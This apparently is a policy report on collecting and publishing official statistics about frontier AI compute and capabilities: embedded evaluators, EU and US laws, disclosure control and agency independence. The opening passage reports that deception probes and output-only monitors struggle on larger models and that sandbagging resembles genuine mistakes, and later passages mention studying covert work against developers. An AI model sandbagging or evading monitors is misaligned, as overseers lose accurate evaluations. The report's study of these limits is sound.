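AISI has also tried *probes*, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They worked well on small models, but both the probes and the monitors were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. Sandbagging can be hard to distinguish from a genuine mistake with a monitor that reads only outputs. Testers need the developer's permission to use probes on closed models, so more independent testing would require more access to the models' internals.

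### Embedded evaluators

METR had some inside access before the developers' pledges of September 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested developers' best internal models and read the models' full reasoning, but it needed the developers' approval to publish non-public facts. METR (2026) also saw confidential material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with too small a sample.

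On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within the company, examine its models and safety practices. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has provided more of this access so far. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may challenge the redactions in public.

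Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, also works with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

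OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

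These projects could produce useful findings, but the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

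Companies have tried to keep more control than this. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of this account.

So far, the pledges have produced more access than published findings, and the evaluators are private organisations working on safety questions. None of the agreements described here provides for regular figures on capabilities or compute. Anthropic considers details of its training and computing power to be trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, so even METR's team may not be free to publish them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' examiners working inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic and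 OpenAI decide which evaluators to let in, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

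## What can governments legally demand from developers?

Developers choose whether to let outside evaluators in, but laws in the European Union and three American states partly limit that choice. Legislators wrote these laws to control dangerous models rather than to produce statistics, so developers mostly have to hand over safety plans and incident reports. Only the EU's law requires them to tell a public body how much compute they used to train a model.

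### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost four times the threshold.

The notification is a self-report. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer may estimate its compute by any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. The estimate must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A 30% margin is good enough for deciding which models the law covers, but it would be poor for a statistical series. If one developer reported 4×10²⁵ FLOP and another 5×10²⁵, the first might have used more.

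The Commission can also demand the technical documentation that developers have to keep, which includes a model's training compute, training time and energy use. It can ask for more only if it needs the information to check compliance, so a quarterly questionnaire on how each company divides its chips between research and customers would be hard to justify.

The Act goes furthest in letting the Commission evaluate a model itself. The Commission can do so when the documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. These evaluations would measure capability independently, although the developer would still provide access. But the Commission has to justify each one separately, so the power suits investigations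 better than regular statistics. The power covers access to models but doesn't explicitly cover entering data centres to count chips.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for withholding information, supplying false information or refusing access for an evaluation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

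The public gets very little of this information. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet, and the Act sets no deadline for the first edition. The list need not include compute figures, but it could still help outside analysts, because a model listed because of its compute would have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

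### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. It imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't require any developer to report the training compute that determines whether it is covered. To describe the law's reach, Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts, who estimated that only a few models had crossed the threshold.

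When large developers release a frontier model, they must publish a report with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a developer can comply by including this information in its own model documentation. Each company can therefore choose its own format and tests, so nobody can reliably combine or compare the reports.

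Every three months, or at another reasonable interval, large developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but unless somebody checks the reports, the state still relies on the companies' own accounts.

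From 1 January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to write an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about serious safety incidents. The state attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. These will be among the first regular official figures on frontier AI in the United States, but they won't be easy to interpret. The number of reported incidents could double because models became more dangerous, because more people used them, or because companies got better at noticing and reporting problems. Counting incidents per developer or per million hours of use would help, but SB 53 doesn't collect the usage data needed for the second measure.

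From 2027, the California Department of Technology will also report each year on whether the law's thresholds still make sense, but it will have to do so without mandatory disclosures of compute.

When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 will produce little data for such an analysis, because it requires neither compute figures nor scores on a common set of tests.

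*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. So far the state mostly has to trust them, because SB 53 gives no agency a specific right to test an unreleased model or read a developer's computing logs. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

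Ziosi and colleagues argue that early decisions, such as how detailed the safety plans must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. Those decisions will also shape its value as a source of data. If California lets each company define an incident in its own way in 2027, later reports will have no consistent baseline. The writers know the system well but aren't all outsiders to it, because one has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

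New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Like California's law, the act will mainly produce developers' own reports on safety.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. If the auditors examine a company's own records, this will be the first of the three state laws to routinely produce audited self-reports. Since the law concerns safety plans, the auditors will presumably check whether a company followed its plan, but they need not certify how many chips it used.

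### What became of the federal compute reports

The United States came close to collecting official compute figures in 2024. President Joe Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models and on large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models.

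In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reporting quarterly. Companies would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. They would also have reported their cybersecurity measures and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities (Insurance Journal, 2024).

Under the proposal, as summarized in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that each quarter. BIS could then have distinguished a company that trained no large model from one that hadn't answered.

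The survey would have covered large training runs and part of the compute stock, but not smaller clusters or how compute was divided between research and customers. Companies would have reported their own figures to BIS, and the proposal did not require BIS to publish totals regularly. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

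The current federal arrangement collects evidence about capabilities but not compute. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The scheme is voluntary because an executive order cannot create new compulsory duties unless Congress has already granted the power (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

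Tests of this kind would be independent measurements if the government chose and ran them, but the public can't tell whether it does. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations urged the White House to publish it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

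Companies may also be under more pressure than "voluntary" implies. De Mooy suggests that developers probably take part because resisting would be worse for them. During the summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. So it could halt a model under existing law, even though no standing rule required the developer to report how much compute it had used.

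De Mooy accepts that some test methods should stay secret. She compares this with export controls on computer hardware, for which the government publishes performance thresholds but keeps its assessments classified. She asks for annual statistics on the number of models reviewed, how long each review took and what the government decided. An agency could compile these statistics from its own files without asking developers for anything. The statistics would show how the testing system was working but would not measure what the models can do.

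### Bills before Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by mid-October, when AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that members were away until after the midterm elections. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

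The leading House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and his allies introduced on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte had released with the Democrat Lori Trahan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the draft contained a duty to disclose information about frontier models and a form of third-party audit. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

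For models that a company uses internally, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to describe in its public safety plan how it decides to use them, send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Independent organisations would also review the company, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None of these requirements would produce a count of compute, and the confidential summaries could contain no figures at all.

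In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of his package could be combined in time for a vote in December. Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it displaces those laws, any statistical series that began with California's 2027 reports could be short.

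Several other proposals would fill different gaps:

- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules that cover, among other things, the computing power used for training. It would exempt fully open-source models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Of these bills, it comes closest to requiring public compute figures, though they would still be self-reports.
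- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research.
- Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. This would allow independent measurement without the developer's consent. Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.
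- Anthropic's own draft would have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, regularly review each large developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

### ARI's proposal on automated research

In October 2026, ARI proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The plan concerns AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. ARI had described a detailed version of such a requirement in August.

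Americans for Responsible Innovation's (ARI) earlier blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover companies that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change. ARI modeled this on American company law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and report important events between them.

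In each filing, the company would report the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in several categories of research, and the share of the AI systems' output that a person had examined. ARI prefers such measures because an auditor could check them against records. Estimates that depend on the company's judgement, such as the hours of human research the AI had replaced, could only supplement them.

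A statistical office would still need a company's total research compute as well as the share used for autonomous work. If that share rose from 20% to 30% while the total doubled, the share would grow by half, but the compute used for autonomous work would triple.

The filings would begin as self-reports. A regulator could examine a company's records when a filing gave it reason to, or send an accredited outside examiner. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements but would be protected if they corrected honest mistakes, because punishing every correction would encourage them to leave errors alone. The government would publish an annual report on the industry but keep individual filings secret, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Because there are so few companies, even industry totals could reveal one company's figures.

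Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for IFP, want companies to publish far more about automated research and think the commercial risks are manageable. But they would make public disclosure compulsory only for matters of risk management and leave the rest to persuasion and industry norms. ARI replies, in effect, that companies hold the evidence and have a reason to keep it private. ARI has the better case for a statistic, because a voluntary series would have gaps exactly when a company had something to hide, and readers could not tell whether a change came from the industry or from a change in which companies answered.

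### Would ordinary statistical law suffice?

Governments already have laws that make businesses answer surveys, so they may be able to collect some figures without a new AI law. In the United States, businesses must answer the Census Bureau's economic census every five years and many of its annual surveys. Many monthly surveys are voluntary under federal law, including the one used to produce the payroll figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also runs compulsory surveys of multinational companies, some of them quarterly.

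In the UK, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets the ONS require businesses to complete its surveys, including monthly ones. Since 2017, the UK Statistics Authority has also been able to require larger companies to hand over data they already hold. It might use this power to obtain cloud companies' billing records.

The penalties are small. A business that ignores a British survey can be fined up to £2,500. The Census Bureau's own statute sets a maximum fine of $500 for a company that refuses to answer and $10,000 for one that deliberately gives a false answer, although general federal law allows larger fines. These sums would be negligible for a company that spends billions on chips. The surveys work mostly because businesses accept them as routine and trust the agency with their answers.

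That trust depends on a legal promise of confidentiality. Under US law, answers given in confidence to a statistical agency may be used only for *statistical purposes*, which means describing groups without identifying anyone in them. The law expressly bars using an identifiable answer for regulation, law enforcement or any other decision about the respondent. An official who leaks one can go to prison for up to five years. In the UK the maximum is two years, and the promise has more exceptions, such as court orders and criminal investigations.

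Regulation has already conflicted with the promise of confidentiality once. Around 1960, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded the company's own copies of its census returns. The Census Bureau could not hand over the originals, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the law did not protect copies in the company's files. Businesses could no longer be sure that regulators would not see their frank answers, and in 1962 Congress extended the protection to those copies.

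An AI survey would face the same conflict. If an agreement capped capabilities work at 15% of a developer's compute, and the developer truthfully reported 21% to the Census Bureau, the Bureau could not warn the regulator. If the law allowed it to, the developer would have a strong reason to report 15% next time, and the statistic would become less accurate just as people began to rely on it. Companies in other industries might also wonder whether their own answers could reach regulators.

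It is safer for regulators to share information with statistical offices than the reverse. BLS already counts jobs from employers' unemployment insurance returns without sharing its survey answers with the agencies that collect those returns. A regulator that collected compute figures could likewise pass them to a statistical office, which would publish the totals. This would preserve the office's promise of confidentiality, but it wouldn't make developers report more honestly, because they would fill in the return knowing that the regulator would see it.

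A new American survey would also have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more respondents. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but the rules presume that a survey of a whole industry reaches that number. The usual rounds of public comment would take at least three months. British surveys are limited to businesses operating in the UK, but most of the chips frontier developers use are abroad.

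Even with a perfect survey law, the agency would depend on developers' answers. The Census Bureau can require a company to report how many chips it has, but its survey powers don't let staff enter a data centre and count them. Under the US Constitution, officials generally need consent or a warrant to inspect business premises, except in a few closely regulated industries. To inspect a developer's logs, an agency would therefore need inspection powers from Congress and staff who could interpret the logs.

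Ordinary statistical law would be most useful for measuring compute stock. Five companies own most of it, and an agency could compare their answers with chip suppliers' records. The agency could also ask developers how they allocate compute, but it would have no comparable outside record to check their answers against. A survey would be of little use for measuring capabilities because it would only collect the scores that developers had given themselves.

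The table covers state laws already in force and those whose duties have yet to take effect. It also includes Executive Order 14409 for comparison, although developers can legally decline to take part.

| Power | Quantity or information | Evidence | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Self-report | European Commission | A list of models, apparently not yet published |
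| EU AI Act: information requests | Training compute and other compliance documents | Self-report | European Commission | No regular figures |
| EU AI Act: evaluations | Capabilities and risks of one model | Independent measurement, with access from the developer | European Commission | No regular figures |
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments and incidents | Self-report | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Company reports; aggregated incident summaries from 2027 |
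| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety plans and incidents | Self-report | Department of Financial Services | Safety plans; the new office's annual reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety plans | Self-report; independent audits from 2028 | State authorities and the public | Safety plans |
| Executive Order 14409 | Capabilities before release | Government tests by unpublished methods | Group led by the National Security Agency | Nothing so far |
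| US compulsory business surveys | Business activity; could include chips | Self-report | Census Bureau or BEA | Totals that don't identify a company |
| UK compulsory business surveys | Business activity; could include chips | Self-report | ONS | Totals that don't identify a company |

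## Can the figures be published when only a few companies are in the table?

Statistical agencies promise businesses confidentiality, so they can publish a total only if nobody can work out one company's answer from it. A total for thousands of farms usually meets this condition, but with only a handful of AI developers, one company may be able to find a rival's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

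Agencies use a set of rules called *disclosure control* to prevent this. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter from sdcTools for European statistical offices, illustrates the problem with a mining example. If company A is the only mining company in a region, the region's mining turnover is A's turnover. If company B also mines there, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

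### Three tests for an unsafe total

Under the *minimum-respondent rule*, a total is unsafe to publish if it covers too few companies, usually fewer than three. The rule prevents rivals from learning a company's exact figure, but they can still estimate it closely if that company dominates the total. For example, if a region has one large mining company with 99% of the turnover and 50 tiny ones, the region's total turnover is almost the same as the large company's.

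Under the *dominance rule*, a total is unsafe to publish if its largest contributors, often the largest one or two, make up more than a set share of it. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service set the limit at 60% for a single respondent, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005).

A dominance rule that checks only the largest company's share can miss the risk that another large company will closely estimate the largest one's figure. In an example from sdcTools, the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest has half of the total, so it passes a 90% limit. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

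The *p% rule* tests for exactly this calculation. A total is unsafe if:

Total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution

The second-largest company can subtract its own figure from the published total to estimate the largest company's figure. The estimate is too high by the combined figures of the other companies, so it will be close if those are small.

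sdcTools recommends this rule over the dominance rule. By 2005, BEA was using it for its surveys of international investment and the Census Bureau for its economic census, and BLS was adopting it. Agencies keep the value of p secret, because anyone who knew it could learn something about the figures they withhold.

### A total that passes and a breakdown that fails

Suppose an agency counts the AI chips that five developers use, in invented units, and sets p at 15.

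| Developer | Newest chips | Older chips | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **47** | **53** | **100** |
| Remainder without the two largest | 2 | 25 | 35 |
| 15% of the largest | 4.5 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Result | Unsafe | Safe on its own | Safe |

The total for all chips passes because the remainder of 35 is far more than 6. If B subtracts its own 25 from the total of 100, it learns only that A has at most 75, while A's actual figure is 40.

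The total for the newest chips fails the disclosure test, even though three companies contribute to it. B can subtract its own 15 from the total of 47 and learn that A's figure is at most 32, which is close to the true figure of 30.

The agency can't publish the total for older chips either. That figure is safe on its own, but anyone could subtract 53 from 100 to recover the 47 that the agency withheld. Withholding a safe figure to protect an unsafe one is called *secondary suppression*. Because of it, the agency may be able to publish a national total but not its useful breakdowns. Readers would learn how many chips the industry had, but not how many were modern. The agency might have to withhold a split between research and serving customers for the same reason.

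Even the total of 100 is less safe than it looks, because the p% rule assumes that each company knows only its own figure. A cloud company that rented B, C and D all their chips would know 55 of the 100 units, so it could work out that A has at most 45, only 12.5% above A's actual figure of 40.

Public estimates also weaken the protection. If B could estimate the combined 35 units of C, D and E to within about 17%, it could work out A's figure to within 15%. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's chips extends more than 25% on either side of its central estimate, so outsiders may not be that accurate yet. As their estimates improve, an agency will find it harder to publish a total based on confidential answers, although those answers will also be less secret.

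### What the agency could publish instead

Leaving out the unsafe figures is the simplest remedy, but it removes the most detail. The agency could instead publish ranges, such as 40 to 50 for the newest chips and 50 to 60 for the older ones. B could then work out that A's figure is at most 35, nearly 17% above the true figure, which just passes the test. The agency would have to fix the ranges in advance, because a range centred on the true figure would reveal it. Ranges also hide changes, since the published range would stay the same if the number of new chips rose from 41 to 49, an increase of almost 20%.

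An *index number* shows growth without revealing the level. The agency sets the first quarter at 100 and publishes 200 if the stock later doubles. But anyone who learns the total for one quarter can calculate the rest. An index of the newest chips would also mostly follow A, which has 64% of them, so rivals could guess much about A's growth.

A *delay* makes the figures less valuable to competitors. But B could do the same subtraction two years later, so the total would still fail the p% rule. The agency would need the companies' consent, or a law that treats old answers as less sensitive. The figures would also arrive too late to give early warning.

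With *company consent*, an agency can publish detailed figures without delaying them. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) could publish sensitive crop and livestock estimates if every company whose data might be revealed agreed. The companies could withdraw their consent, and NASS renewed the agreements every five years. NASS didn't allow this for the Census of Agriculture.

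In the invented table, releasing the total for the newest chips would require B's consent as well as A's, because A could subtract its own 30 from 47 and work out that B's figure is at most 17, about 13% above its true value. Either company could withdraw consent when the figures became embarrassing, leaving a gap in the series. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar weakness in the evidence on automated AI research, which depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

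An agency can also avoid the problem by not promising full protection. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) did this for some figures on energy supply, where a few large companies dominate and suppression would have removed much of the useful detail. EIA announced the policy in advance and invited public comments. When it then asked companies for their data, it warned them that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate their answers from the published figures.

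This is probably the best precedent for AI compute, because EIA also had too few respondents and still published. But it gives companies more reason to distort their answers, so the agency would need other records to check them against. European trade statistics use a milder version that protects only companies that ask for it, but frontier AI developers probably would ask.

### Could a law make the figures public?

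If a law required each developer to publish its own compute, there would be no confidential answers to protect. In the United States, such a law might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, which limits what the government can force a company to say.

A court decision on climate reporting suggests where the limits may lie. On 9 November a federal appeals court allowed California to make large companies publish the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The court treated these as factual data about a company's business. It found that California probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish their own judgements about climate-related financial risk.

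By analogy, a state could probably defend a duty to publish training compute more easily than a duty to predict how dangerous the next model will be. Requiring a cloud company to publish how much compute its customers use might be harder to defend. But the decision was a preliminary ruling by two judges to one, and no court has applied it to AI compute.

The European Union, by contrast, keeps the figures for each data centre confidential under its rules of March 2024, so only national-level data are public. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group, had both proposed the confidentiality clause and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission told them that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Microsoft said it supported more transparency while protecting confidential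 business information.

People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures. Even with the secrecy clause, only 36% of eligible data centres have reported, and the Commission considers only 80% of the data they sent accurate and reliable. The response might have been even worse if the figures had been published. In May, EU lawmakers asked the Commission to drop the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*).

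### Figures that nobody gave in confidence

Disclosure control protects answers that companies give in confidence, so it doesn't stop an agency from publishing what it learns by counting the cooling fans in a satellite image or testing a model that anyone can use. Epoch AI already publishes compute estimates for named developers, and CAISSI has published scores for named models. Other constraints still apply, such as image licences, the model's terms of access and official secrets laws. The agency would also have to be careful with estimates that name a company, because a wrong one could damage that company.

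An agency that has both outside estimates and confidential returns must keep them separate. Suppose it estimates from satellite images that a developer has 50 units of compute, and the developer reports 40 in its confidential return. If the agency lowers its published estimate to 41, it has more or less revealed the return. One solution is for a team that never sees the returns to produce the outside estimates. The agency might then publish an estimate that some of its staff know is wrong, which is awkward but keeps its promise of confidentiality to the company.

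### Would publication give away trade secrets?

The companies' case is strongest for details of how they build their models. In a lawsuit against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer could make a similar argument about compute. A rival that learned how it divided its chips between different kinds of training could copy the division without paying for the experiments behind it.

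In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had claimed that forced disclosure would take its property, but the judge found this too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). Appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026), but had not published a decision by 28 November.

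Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already released summaries under the law. So at least two of xAI's competitors could accept disclosure at that level of detail. A company's total compute would probably reveal less about its methods than a list of its data sources, and an industry total would reveal even less.

The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* argues that industry-level technical metrics are "likely well understood by most or all frontier AI companies" in the United States and China. These metrics include how much models improve with more compute, and how much of their progress comes from better data or algorithms. If rivals already know these figures, keeping them secret mainly withholds them from the public and governments.

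The Institute for Progress also wants each company to publish how it divides its compute. It accepts that rivals may not already know this, but thinks the public interest outweighs the commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially if foreign companies lack comparable knowledge.

The claim about what rivals know is plausible, but the institute offers little direct evidence for it. OpenAI's leaked memo on Anthropic's electrical power suggests that developers keep track of each other's compute. But an estimate of a rival's total power doesn't show how the rival uses it. The argument is therefore stronger for publishing an industry total than for publishing one company's allocation.

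The industry norms the institute would rely on seem to be getting weaker. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

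### Would the figures help an attacker?

A capability score is much less useful to an attacker than the records of the test. Knowing that a model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks does not show someone how to carry one out, but the transcripts of those six attempts might, and so might the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. The score could still help a criminal choose a model, particularly one that anyone can download.

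An agency could therefore publish a broad score for cybersecurity or biology and withhold the results for individual tasks. For example, it could report that models were getting better at biology without saying which step in recovering a virus a particular model explained best. If its tests found a weakness the developer could fix, the agency could wait for the fix before publishing details. Officials cited security as grounds for halting CAISSI's public reports, but security is a clearer reason to withhold transcripts than to withhold every score.

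*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could disclose a model's expected compute and capability level before training it, either publicly or to trusted partners. A government could receive the detailed version and publish only a summary.

The same distinction applies to compute. A national total is of almost no use to a saboteur, but a plan of one site's power supply and cooling could be useful, even though satellite images already show part of it.

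### What if the figures move markets?

An official count of AI chips could move the share prices of Nvidia and the large cloud companies, so anyone who saw it early could profit. Agencies already face this problem with jobs and inflation figures. They fix release times in advance and limit how many staff see a figure early.

Under an *embargo*, journalists receive the figures early and agree not to publish before a set time. Until 2020, the US Labor Department enforced this for the jobs report with a "lock-up", in which reporters read the figures and prepared their articles in a room with no outside communication. This gave reporters time to understand the numbers, but it also let news services sell traders a very fast feed at the moment of release.

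With *simultaneous release*, everyone gets the figures at the same moment, usually on the agency's website. This is fairer but still depends on the agency's staff and computers. In August 2024, BLS posted a preliminary benchmark revision more than half an hour late, and several banks got the number by telephone before it appeared online. Staff need a clear rule that nobody outside the agency receives a figure until the public can see it.

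Each developer in an AI series would know its own figures before publication, and no embargo could prevent that. In the invented table, A knows 40% of the total before anyone else. A developer may also need to see its model's test score early to check for mistakes. The agency could limit that check to a day or two and forbid the developer to share the score or trade on it. It could publish the compute figures after the large chip and cloud companies had reported their quarterly results. This would delay the figures by a few weeks, but they would contain less new information to trade on.

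## What protects the publisher from political pressure?

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on the day it published weak job figures. In June 2026 his officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, to stop issuing public reports. BLS still publishes figures that embarrass the government, but CAISSI has published very little since.

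### The dismissal at BLS

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported slow job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote that the figures were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad, and that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he mainly blamed her for an overestimate of 818,000 jobs under President Biden.

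That accusation doesn't fit the dates. BLS announced the overestimate in August 2024, less than three months before the election. An agency trying to help Harris would have kept quiet. William Beach, who ran BLS during Trump's first term, called the president's complaints "totally groundless". Bloom, Groshen and colleagues write in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026) that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence.

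Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. A long-serving deputy ran the agency for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that BLS would explain it to the public beforehand.

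Hours before that vote, BLS cut its May and June estimates by 103,000 jobs, its largest such revision since the one before McEntarfer's dismissal. It has also reported job losses in several months since she left, which suggests that nobody is altering the figures to please the president. In September 2025 the administration called BLS "broken" after a large benchmark revision. The much smaller benchmark revision in August 2026 went almost unnoticed, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026).

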